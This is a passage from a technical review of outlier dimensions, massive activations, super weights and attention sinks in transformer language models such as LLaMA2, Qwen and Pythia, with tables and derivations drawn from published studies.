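As models grow from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, outliers spread from 62 to 100 per cent of layers and from 28 to 75 per cent of tokens. Dettmers and colleagues called this a phase shift, and it became the best-known claim about outlier dimensions. If it were right, outliers would look like a separate phenomenon that appears suddenly at a certain model size.

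The table doesn't support so precise a threshold. The 6-billion model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the 6.7-billion model is one Meta trained with its Fairseq software, so they differ in much more than size. The Fairseq family has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the change could have happened anywhere in that range, gradually or suddenly. The outliers also affect fewer layers and tokens at 2.7 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion.

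When Dettmers and colleagues plotted outliers against perplexity instead of model size, they saw a gradual exponential rise and wrote that "there is nothing sudden about emergence". This is convincing for the number of outlier channels, which never falls as perplexity improves, but less so for the share of layers affected, which still jumps from 62 to 100 per cent while perplexity moves only from 13.8 to 13.3.

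Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested the role of model size more directly by training models with the same architecture but different training settings. Converting their 6-billion-parameter models to 8 bits reduced accuracy by 0.09 per cent with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36 per cent with a weight decay of 0.001. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, increased this accuracy loss. Limiting the size of the gradient reduced it, as did training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of magnitudes than float16.

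With the best settings, a model of 52 billion parameters, nearly eight times the supposed critical size, lost only about a quarter of one per cent, whereas Dettmers and colleagues had seen large OPT models fall to random performance under a similar conversion. These comparisons measure the harm from conversion, which is only an indirect sign of outliers. The weight-decay effect is also far too small to explain OPT's collapse by itself. But Ahmadian and colleagues show that size alone does not make harmful outliers inevitable, and the threshold at 6.7 billion parameters is best read as a feature of the models that Dettmers and colleagues had available.

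### The direct comparison in LLaMA2

In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues searched for outlier dimensions in models whose massive activations they had already located. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which carried massive activations.

A channel counts as an outlier dimension only if it reaches a magnitude of 6 at about 246 of a text's 4,096 tokens, whereas LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only two tokens. The comparison therefore tests whether the massive channels are also large at many ordinary tokens. In these two models they are not, at least by this criterion.

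The lack of overlap rules out the idea that massive activations are simply the highest peaks of outlier dimensions, but it does not suggest that the two tend to avoid the same channels. If 10 outlier dimensions and 2 massive channels were placed at random among LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 channels, the chance of no overlap would be about 99.5 per cent. For LLaMA2-13B, which has 5,120 channels, it would be about 99 per cent. Showing a real separation would require many more models, or a measure that uses every channel instead of a short list.

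The cut-off of 6 is another weakness. Dettmers and colleagues applied it to the inputs of the attention and feed-forward matrices, where most of the vectors have already been normalised. Sun, Chen and colleagues normally measured the unnormalised residual stream, and if they did so here, a value of 6 meant something different, because how extreme it is in the stream depends on the overall size of the model's activations. The top 1 per cent of magnitudes begins at 1.1 in one LLaMA2-7B hidden state and at 1.9 in one from LLaMA2-13B, which may partly explain why the larger model has more outlier dimensions.

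In other models, outlier dimensions and massive activations do overlap, as in channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B and the leading channels of GPT2-Medium. Outlier dimensions can also exist without massive activations. This happens in MAE ViT-L, and in gpt-oss on the actual tokens of the text.

### How one cause could produce both

Suppose a block adds a(t) · w to the stream, where w is a fixed vector and the coefficient a(t) depends on the token t. Channel c receives a(t) · w_c. Let w_c be 50, and consider three patterns of coefficients.

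| Coefficient at first token | Coefficient elsewhere | Value at first token | Value elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | Outlier dimension |
| 40 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.5 | Massive activation |
| 40 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 10 | Both |

The same large weight applies to every token, and only the response varies. One process that creates large weights could therefore produce outlier dimensions, massive activations, or both in one channel, even though an outlier dimension is a property of a whole channel and a massive activation is a property of a single number.

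The LLaMA2 result does rule out the simplest version of this idea, in which a single vector w produces all the large channels. Those channels would then follow the same pattern across tokens and differ only in scale. An outlier dimension is larger than the massive channels at many ordinary tokens, so it would also be larger at the first token, but the massive activation is the largest value there. Outlier dimensions and massive activations in LLaMA2 must therefore come from at least two different vectors. If they share a cause, it must be whatever makes training produce large weights in a few channels. One candidate is the Adam optimiser, which scales the update to each weight separately.

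Recent papers often treat outlier dimensions and massive activations together. Qiu and colleagues describe both as ways of rescaling, and the largest activation that Chen, Tian and colleagues report for each model could belong to either. But the two could serve a similar function and still have different causes. Qwen3-Next, which has gates on attention, lacks the extreme values at the first token but still has outlier dimensions, so the gates appear to affect the two differently.

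### What outlier dimensions do

Massive activations barely vary from text to text, so outlier dimensions would clearly differ from them if they carried information about the text. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) found in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* that some of them do. They fine-tuned eight models with fewer than 500 million parameters each on five tasks with two possible answers. They then used only the channel with the highest variance to choose an answer, according to whether its value was above or below a cut-off.

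| Model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

In GPT-2, a single channel out of 768 did nearly as well on average as the whole model, but results varied widely between tasks. With a single channel, Pythia-410M lost nothing on one task and fell to chance on another. In BERT, the highest-variance channel did poorly on a question-answering task, but the fifth-highest came within 0.6 per cent of the full model.

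Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this about massive activations. Rudman and colleagues defined an outlier dimension as a channel whose variance is at least five times the average. A channel that held exactly 1,000 on every text would have no variance, so their definition excludes constant channels and favors those that carry information. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to separate the two answers and may spread that separation over many channels, so one channel can predict the answer even if the model doesn't store it specifically there. Accuracy from a single channel also rose with the channel's variance, which suggests that outlier dimensions differ from other channels in degree more than in kind.

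Some outlier dimensions, however, behave much like constants. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a channel as an outlier if its median magnitude over 50,000 texts was in the top 1 per cent of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such channels. Setting them to zero in Pythia-12B lowered next-word accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, while zeroing the same number of random channels changed it by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

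When Macocco and colleagues did the reverse and kept only the 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts. It predicted only 195 different tokens across all the texts, compared with about 7,250 when they kept 36 random channels. The outlier dimensions add a nearly constant amount to the scores of very common words, even where a common word would be wrong. In texts where Pythia-12B predicts "States", for example, the outlier dimensions still favour "the", but the other channels together outweigh them.

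Five of the eight models follow this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the final scores nearly cancel, and removing these dimensions lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Macocco and colleagues suggest that they may function more like massive activations, but did not test this. BERT also differs from the pattern. Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicts common words more often when its outliers are disabled. The two results do not strictly conflict, because BERT fills in hidden words and its outliers were disabled in every layer, but outlier dimensions clearly do not all have the same function.

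According to Macocco and colleagues, last-layer outlier dimensions differ from massive activations in being large across most inputs, less extreme and more numerous. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of layer, because massive activations usually fade before the last layer, and most of the last-layer outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. The results distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions in the last layer, but not necessarily from those in the middle of the network.

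Massive activations and last-layer outlier dimensions both act as biases. Massive activations supply a constant at a few tokens, which affects the computation of later blocks. The constant from last-layer outlier dimensions is present at nearly every token and affects the choice of the next word.

Outlier dimensions and massive activations also seem to develop differently during training. Pythia-12B had 38 outlier dimensions in its last layer at step 4,000, and only 11 of them were still outliers at the end of training. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the three channels that eventually dominated the sink token were already the three largest by about step 4,000. The models differ in size and the studies use different layers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

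### The measurement that would settle it

Most of the evidence comes from lists of channels that pass some cut-off, and two short lists can fail to overlap by chance. A better test would measure every channel's magnitude at the spike token and its median magnitude at ordinary tokens, within a single layer. If massive activations and outlier dimensions are extremes of one population, there should be many channels with values between the two, and channels that are large on one measure should tend to be large on the other. Two separate groups with few channels in between would favour two phenomena.

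Even a clear pattern in a finished model would leave the cause uncertain, because a single channel can receive large values from two unrelated sources. Researchers would therefore need to take both measurements throughout training, in several runs with different random starting weights. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two released versions of BERT-base have their outliers in different channels, so the channel numbers mean little. The runs should also vary one suspected cause at a time, such as the optimiser, the normalisation or a gate on attention. If each change that shrinks the values at the spike token also shrinks the outlier dimensions by a similar proportion, the two probably share a cause. If, after allowing for any change in the model's overall scale, some changes remove one and leave the other at full size, they are separate phenomena that sometimes occur in the same channel.

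## What writes the large values, and why at one depth

In most of the language models that researchers have traced, one or two early feed-forward blocks write the massive activations. The weights of these blocks explain fairly well why the same few channels always grow together, but less well why the first token triggers the massive activations. Nobody has yet explained why the blocks that write them are at layer 2 in one family of models and at layer 7 in another.

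### The path of a first token

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's values are no larger than those of other tokens after layer 1 and the attention block of layer 2. The feed-forward block of layer 2 then adds values in the thousands to a few of the first token's channels. Up to layer 30, later blocks typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to these channels, so the large values stay almost unchanged. The feed-forward block of layer 31 adds values of about the same size as the large values but with the opposite sign, which returns the channels to an ordinary range. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a late block that cancels massive activations a step-down block.

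They found the same pattern in other Llama and Qwen models. The table numbers layers from 1, and its step-up layer for LLaMA3-8B comes from *House of Cards*. The last column gives the share of vocabulary tokens that acquire massive activations when placed first in a text.

| Model | Layers | Step-up layer | Step-down layers | Vocabulary that spikes in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 99.65% |
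| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 | 99.65% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 32 | 2 | 32 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 99.93% |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block. Attention blocks do some of the cancelling, and in Qwen3-14B the attention block of layer 40 does all of it.

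Fahradyan and colleagues tested the role of the residual stream by removing the residual connections. Large values still appeared in early layers, but most did not reach later layers. This is good evidence that the long plateau comes from the stream carrying the values forward rather than from each block writing them again.

### What sets the first token apart

Because the first token can attend only to itself, each head passes on that token's value vector unmixed. If x is the token's normalised vector, the attention block's output is

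F(x) = Σ_h W_O,h · W_V,h · x = W x,

where the sum runs over the heads and W is the same matrix for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this fixed map turns almost any first token towards the direction that the step-up block amplifies.

To test whether a token's meaning matters, researchers placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. Between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent became spike tokens there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial values.

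A fixed linear map does not by itself send different tokens in the same direction, so the tokens must already have something in common. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, suggest that it is a shared component in their value vectors. In their simplified model, every value vector has length 1 and combines a shared unit vector m with a part r_i of its own, at right angles to m:

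v_i = α · m + √(1 − α²) · r_i.

If the individual parts are independent and a token gives weight p_i to token i, the expected squared length of the attention output is

α² + (1 − α²) · Σ_i p_i².

At the first token, the sum of the squared weights and the length are both 1. With α = 0.6 and equal weights on 64 tokens, the sum is 1/64 and the length falls to about 0.61, because the individual parts largely cancel. Peng and colleagues measured a similar fall in the first layer of LLaMA3.1-8B, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th.

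They infer that the feed-forward blocks detect the first token by its output, which is longer and steadier in direction than those of other tokens. Their model explains why the output is longer but not why its direction is steadier. Averaging removes the individual parts and keeps the shared one, so in the example the later token's output is closer in direction to m (cosine 0.99) than the first token's is (0.6). Length is also a weak cue. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the second token's output has length 0.82, only about 6 per cent less than the first token's, yet second tokens rarely become spike tokens.

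An intervention gives better evidence that isolation matters. Peng and colleagues report that when Li and others (2026) prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, the token became an attention sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but merely lengthening the token's vector did not. These experiments measured attention sinks, not massive activations, so they support the account only to the extent that the two occur together.

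Delimiters may become spike tokens because some heads in the early layers largely isolate them from other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as the learned gains of RMSNorm. Their large entries therefore fall in channels with large gains, and normalisation leaves their vectors longer than those of other tokens. Several early heads then direct most of a delimiter's attention to itself, which makes it resemble a first token, since a first token can attend only to itself. This cannot be the full explanation, because in LLaMA2-7B only the first full stop or line break of a text becomes a spike token, even though later full stops start from the same embedding.

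Isolation does not always produce a sink either. The first token in Mistral-7B also attends only to itself, but Peng and colleagues found a sink at the first position in only 1.9 per cent of heads without the BOS token, compared with 87.5 per cent with it. In LLaMA3.1-8B, removing BOS weakened the sinks only in the first two layers. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, though they did not test this explanation. Each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the first token of a long training text soon falls outside the window, and they suggest that Mistral came to depend on the BOS embedding instead.

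GPT-2 has a more direct cue, because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink at the first position to three components: the first feed-forward block's transformation of the position vector, a learned bias in the queries, and structure in the key projection. Models that lack any one of the three still develop sinks, so trained models can evidently mark their first token in more than one way.

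### The quadratic amplifier

A step-up block has to turn a modest difference in direction into values in the thousands. Sun, Canziani and colleagues derive how it does so from the feed-forward formula of the Llama family. Write g_i and u_i for the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and D_ki for the entry of W_down that connects intermediate unit i to channel k. The block's output in channel k is then

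F(x)_k = Σ_i D_ki · SiLU(g_i · x) · (u_i · x).

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive (SiLU(5) is 4.97) and close to zero when z is large and negative. At the spike tokens of LLaMA2-7B, applying SiLU changes the vector of intermediate values only slightly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore replace SiLU(z) with z:

F(x)_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki · (g_i · x) · (u_i · x) = xᵀ U_k x, with U_k = Σ_i D_ki · g_i u_iᵀ.

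Only the symmetric part of U_k affects the result. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_j and perpendicular unit eigenvectors s_j, so

F(x)_k ≈ Σ_j λ_j · (s_j · x)².

For channels that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the others. For ordinary channels, none stands out. Keep only the dominant eigenvalue, λ_k, and its eigenvector, s. With the gains folded into the weight matrices, x has length √d, so s · x = √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and x. Squaring this gives

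F(x)_k ≈ λ_k · (s · x)² = λ_k · d · cos² θ.

(The printed version in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* has √d · cos θ here, which leaves out the square.)

Because the output grows with the square of s · x, the block writes much more to tokens aligned with s than to others. In LLaMA2-7B, where d is 4,096, a perfectly aligned token receives 4,096 times λ_k. For a vector in a random direction, cos² θ averages 1/4,096, so it receives about λ_k. If the output grew only in proportion to s · x, an aligned token would receive about 64 times as much as a typical one. With the square, an eigenvalue of about 0.62 would be enough to write 2,557, the average size of this model's largest activation, to a perfectly aligned token.

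The affected channels also share nearly the same trigger direction, s. This is what one would expect if a few intermediate units did most of the work. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that certain units have unusually large entries in W_down, and that for these units g_i and u_i point in almost the same direction. If both point along s, with lengths a and b, unit i adds

D_ki · a · b · (s · x)²

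to channel k. Only D_ki differs between channels, so all the channels with a large D_ki rise together and in fixed proportions, whichever token sets them off. In LLaMA3-8B, the channels with exceptionally large U_k matrices are 788, 1384 and 4062, and these are also the ones that carry massive activations.

The four largest magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B fit this prediction. They form two pairs, and the ratio of the larger value to the smaller is nearly the same in both. If the second pair belongs to a delimiter, as seems likely, the delimiter and the first token activate the same amplifier. The delimiter's values are 31 per cent of the first token's, which the formula would give if the delimiter's cos θ were 55 per cent of the first token's.

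Spike tokens can differ before they reach the step-up block, as long as each has a sizeable component along s. In LLaMA2-7B, their vectors point in various directions before the block and become nearly identical only after it.

### A single input channel as the gate

In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues challenged the step that replaces SiLU(z) with z. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* compares SiLU's input and output vectors at the first token. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. The table also gives the proposed gate channel in each model.

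| Model | Step-up layer | Cosine | Length ratio | Gating channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 2 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 |

Only LLaMA2-7B comes close to satisfying the assumption, and even there SiLU removes about a fifth of the vector's length.

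Mao and colleagues argue that a single channel of the block's normalised input controls whether massive activations appear. In one of the short random-token texts they gave LLaMA3.2-1B, channel 894 was 8.8 at the first token, where no other channel reached 2. At the other four tokens, it was between −0.76 and 1.03. From inputs of this size, the block writes values of up to about 400.

They explain the growth with a theorem about what happens when one input channel becomes very large. Let x now stand for the value in channel i, and hold all the other channels fixed. Write A_ji and B_ji for the weights that connect channel i to unit j in W_gate and W_up. As x grows, the input to SiLU at unit j approaches x · A_ji. If A_ji is positive, SiLU passes it on almost unchanged, and if A_ji is negative, SiLU reduces it to nearly zero. The other factor approaches x · B_ji. The output is therefore roughly

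F ≈ x² · Σ_j A_ji · B_ji · D_j,

where D_j is the j-th column of W_down and the sum covers only units with a positive A_ji. When x is large and negative, as in the gating channels of Qwen2.5-1.5B and QwQ-32B, the units with a negative A_ji contribute instead.

The theorem applies to every input channel of every feed-forward block of this design. Channel 894 stands out because of the model's weights. When channel 894 is large, unit 1417 alone supplies 99.98 per cent of the sum, measured by the squared lengths of the terms. That unit's column of W_down has a few very large entries, in the channels where the massive activations appear. Mao and colleagues scanned all 2,048 input channels and found no other that depends so completely on one unit.

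They also tested the block on meaningless input. They drew a value for every channel from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, gave each value a random sign, and swapped the largest value into channel 894. The output contained massive activations, but not when they swapped the largest value into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead. Using a heavier tail, which puts a larger value in channel 894, raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400. They tested only two control channels, but the scan of the weights makes it less likely that many others would work equally well.

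Even so, "controlled by a single channel" is too strong. Mao and colleagues identify the gate as the channel where the inputs of the first and second tokens differ most. That rule selects exactly one channel in any model, however many contribute. They acknowledge that the pattern is more diffuse in a few models. Setting channel 894 to zero at the first token also left the attention sink in the next layer at full strength, which suggests that other channels can still trigger the block.

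The disagreement with Sun, Canziani and colleagues is smaller than it appears in the table. The cosine of 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B is computed over thousands of intermediate units, most of which have little to do with massive activations. A unit that writes massive activations almost certainly has a large positive input to SiLU, because SiLU would otherwise suppress its output. For such an input, SiLU(z) is close to z, so both accounts give the same squared term for that unit, and the gating channel may just be the largest entry of the trigger direction.

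In the pure quadratic form, reversing the sign of the input leaves the output unchanged. But in LLaMA3.2-1B, massive activations appeared when Mao and colleagues set channel 894 to 25 and disappeared when they set it to −25. SiLU therefore makes the block respond to only one side of the trigger direction, an effect that the quadratic approximation omits.

### Super weights

Much of the amplification depends on very few weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that LLaMA-7B can't generate text without one particular entry of W_down in an early layer. They call this entry a super weight. Removing 7,000 other outlier weights, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

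Unlike the zeroing experiments on massive activations, this comparison includes other weights as large as the super weight, and it shows that a weight's importance doesn't depend on its size. It doesn't show this for activations, because removing the super weight also removes an activation far larger than any other.

The super weights in a table published by Apple closely match the amplifier. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight is in layer 2 and connects unit 7890 to channel 2533, one of the model's two massive channels. Mao and colleagues, working from the gating channel, also identify unit 7890 as one of the two dominant units in that model. In Phi-3-mini, super weights connect unit 808 to channels 525, 1113 and 1693, as expected if a single unit writes to several channels at once. Two layers later, super weights connect unit 2723 to the same three channels.

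Still, a single weight is not the whole mechanism. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) describes an experiment that compressed the matrix containing LLaMA2-7B's super weight to its strongest components, then added components back. Restoring the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover the activation outliers.

Oh, Shin and Oh (*House of Cards*) intervened one step earlier in the block. They identified the intermediate units with the largest values and zeroed the rows of W_gate and W_up that feed them. Disabling five units in one layer raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.75 to 104.57 in LLaMA3-8B and from 2.68 to 11,136 in LLaMA3-70B. When they instead kept the rows for these five units and zeroed all the others in that layer, perplexity rose only to 10.15 and 3.47. In this layer, writing the large values seems to matter more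 than everything else the block does.

Raman and colleagues zeroed the oversized intermediate values in LLaMA2-13B with almost no loss of quality, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Zeroing the rows that produce those values should have nearly the same effect, yet Oh and colleagues report a clear drop in performance across the Llama families with as few as three units disabled. The collapse after removing a super weight is further evidence against Raman and colleagues' result.

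Some models replace each feed-forward block with a set of blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In Mixtral-8x7B, Oh and colleagues found that the router strongly favours one expert for the BOS token in the layer where massive activations first appear. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* attributes the massive activations in such models to a handful of experts. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made it produce repetitive and uninformative text.

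### One layer or several

Shi and colleagues make the strongest claim about depth, that massive activations come from a single layer. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where they found two contributing causes. The first token's large entries fall in channels with large RMSNorm gains, so the token enters the feed-forward block with a much longer vector than other tokens do. The block then amplifies that vector further.

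Experiments tested the two causes by removing each in turn. Without the normalisation before the feed-forward block, massive activations still formed but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, they still appeared in the middle layers and then faded with depth. The second result fits poorly with the title *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, because if only one block could write the values, removing it should have prevented them.

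Other models depart from the single-layer pattern. Qwen2.5-7B has two step-up blocks, and OLMo-7B has super weights in four layers, the 2nd, 3rd, 8th and 25th, all leading to channel 269. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports the ratio of the largest values to the typical value in each feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average ratio is between 5 and 10 in most layers, but about 41 and 52 in layers 2 and 3, and about 50 in layer 21 of 24. The late peak may come from a step-down block. Shi and colleagues also saw massive activations return at the first token in the last two layers, but could not explain why.

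The layer at which the large values appear depends partly on how researchers define it. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in LLaMA3.1-8B and at layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version. Peng and colleagues found that the first token's vector in LLaMA3.1-8B is already long and nearly uniform after two layers. Shi and colleagues' method may be detecting a later rise.

Most models nevertheless write nearly all their large values within a layer or two. Normalisation may explain this. In the earlier example with 4,096 channels, one value of 1,000 shrank all the other entries nearly sixteenfold in the next block's input. If a later block's trigger direction lay mainly in those other channels, its quadratic response would be about 250 times weaker. The first block to write large values would then largely prevent later blocks from doing the same. This would also explain why large values appeared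 elsewhere when Shi and colleagues removed the block at layer 7. Testing this conjecture would require finding a similar trigger direction in the blocks that take over after such a removal.

It also would not explain which layer comes first. In the Llama 3 family, the step-up layer is 2 of 32, 4 of 80 or 6 of 126, which is roughly 5 to 6 per cent of the way through. In Qwen3 it is layer 7 whether the model has 36 layers or 40. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say why a particular channel becomes the gate during training, and the choice of layer is also unexplained.

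### A smooth amplifier with few triggers

The amplifier's formula does not separate massive activations from ordinary large ones. It squares the value in the gating channel, so doubling that value quadruples the output. In the random text from LLaMA3.2-1B, channel 894 held 8.8 at the first token and at most 1.03 at the others. The first token's input was already more than eight times the next largest, and squaring would make its output about 73 times the next largest, although the formula is only rough for small values.

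The separation between tokens therefore begins before the step-up block. The causal mask sharply separates the first token from the rest at that stage, but delimiters make the distinction less sharp because they can also attend mostly to themselves. The second pair of values in LLaMA2-7B, at 31 per cent of the first pair, seems to be an intermediate case.

The separation between channels comes from the weights. In LLaMA2-7B, exceptionally large U_k matrices occur only in the step-up and step-down blocks. This is evidence that massive activations in the trained network have a different source from other large values, but it does not show whether those weights were always distinct or grew out of a continuous range, as the leading channels of Pythia-410m seem to have done.

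Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether models need this amplifier by training 7-billion-parameter models with other kinds of block. The baseline uses SwiGLU, the gated design described above. The second model uses the older GeLU block, which has two matrices with a smooth nonlinear function between them. The third replaces each feed-forward block with a single linear layer, and the fourth uses extra attention layers instead.

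| Block | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| GeLU | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Linear | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 637 |

The GeLU result shows that massive activations do not require the quadratic form. A GeLU block does not multiply two functions of its input together, so its output grows only about linearly for large inputs. Its largest activation is still almost as large as the baseline's.

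The linear and attention-only models built up their large values over several layers, not in one step. This gradual growth undermines the 2024 argument that a sudden start points to a separate mechanism. How suddenly the values appear depends on how much a single block can amplify them, and models whose blocks amplify weakly still develop activations in the hundreds. Their values are smaller, but the linear model also predicts text considerably worse, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

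## Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

In ordinary pretrained language models, massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens, and the prevailing view has been that the activations cause the sinks. This is largely right for trained models with the standard pre-norm design, where the sinks usually weaken or disappear when researchers prevent massive activations from forming. But the relationship does not hold for all models. Models trained with other kinds of normalisation develop about as many sinks with much smaller activations, and some training settings seem to produce enormous activations with few sinks.

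### From a large value to a fixed key

Sun, Canziani and colleagues state the causal claim in its strongest form. Normalisation turns every spike token into nearly the same vector, with a few large entries and the rest near zero. A head therefore computes nearly the same key for every spike token in every text. If the head's queries lie close to that key, the spike tokens receive most of its attention.

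The four largest magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B illustrate the first step. Suppose the two massive channels have magnitudes 2,622 and 1,547 at the first token and 802 and 477.3 at a full stop, and every other channel has magnitude 1. If we ignore the gains, RMSNorm scales the massive channels to 55.1 and 32.5 at the first token and to 54.9 and 32.7 at the full stop. It scales the other channels to 0.02 at the first token and 0.07 at the full stop. The two tokens therefore enter the next block almost identical, although the full stop's large values were less than a third of the first token's.

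A head then multiplies this vector by its key matrix W_K, in which each channel c has its own column w_c. If a and b are the massive channels and x_a and x_b their normalised values, the spike token's key is

k_s = W_K x ≈ x_a · w_a + x_b · w_b.

Nothing on the right depends on the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B. Because k_s is fixed, the score that the spike token receives depends only on the other token's query. A head whose queries all have a sizeable component along k_s will score the spike token highly on any text. (This derivation leaves out the rotary position encoding of Llama models, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the score also depends on distance.)

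Every head in a layer receives the same normalised vector for the spike token, but many heads form no sink. The difference comes from the heads' weights. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike token's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In a head without a sink, these queries are about equally far from both kinds of key, so the spike token has no constant advantage and attention depends on the content of the text.

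Sun, Canziani and colleagues support this with two-dimensional maps of the queries and keys in one representative head of each kind. The maps are weak evidence because t-SNE, the method used to make them, distorts distances, and attention depends on dot products rather than distances. Gu and colleagues provide stronger evidence from LLaMA3-8B, where they measured the first token's key and found that it has nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries.

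### Attention before and after the step-up block

Sun, Chen and colleagues compared attention scores across the layers of LLaMA2-7B, averaged over all heads in each layer, using the opening of a set of multiple-choice questions about machine learning as input. Massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards attention falls mostly on the two spike tokens. There, the scores from ordinary tokens to each other are mostly negative, while their scores to the spike tokens are slightly positive.

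A modest difference in attention scores is enough to create a sink. If a spike token scores 1 and 99 ordinary tokens each score −4, softmax gives the spike token 60 per cent of the attention weight.

The timing fits the causal claim but does not establish it, since other things change between layers 2 and 3. The location of the sinks is better evidence. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations, and only the first token is a sink. In LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, later tokens with massive activations also draw heavy attention, which a preference for the first position would not explain. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports a similar result from moving the BOS token to the sixteenth position. In Llama-3.2-3B, the relocated token was a sink and had massive activations, and both began at the same layer.

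The same paper tested texts made of a single repeated token, and none of five models had a sink at the first position. In Llama-style models, which encode position only in the attention scores, all tokens of such a text have identical value vectors. Any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every token has the same activations as the first. If the first token has massive activations, all the others do too, and none stands out. Adding one different token produced a sink at the first position in 68 to 80 per cent of heads in LLaMA2-7B and 42 to 55 per cent in Qwen2-7B, but in almost no heads in Pythia-1B. A massive activation therefore attracts attention only if most other tokens lack one.

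Shi and colleagues also found that sinks appear in the layers after massive activations begin. They conclude that sinks result from the collapse of the first token's vector and are not an artefact of softmax. The collapse may well contribute, but their evidence does not rule out softmax, and Gu and colleagues' sigmoid experiments showed that requiring attention weights to sum to one is at least part of the cause.

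### Compression valleys

In the middle layers of many language models, the vectors of a text's tokens appear to collapse onto very few directions, then spread out again near the last layer. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues attribute both this "compression valley" and attention sinks to massive activations in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025).

They measure compression by putting the vectors of all tokens at one layer into a matrix, one row per token. The matrix has singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Let p_j be σ_j² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The entropy

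H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

is low when a few directions account for nearly all the squared length.

Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

σ_1² ≥ M + αR, and therefore p_1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R).

If the first vector in a 1,000-token text is 100 times as long as each of the others and perpendicular to them, M is about ten times R, so p_1 is at least 0.91. Their bound then limits the entropy to about 1.3 bits, compared with a maximum of about 10.

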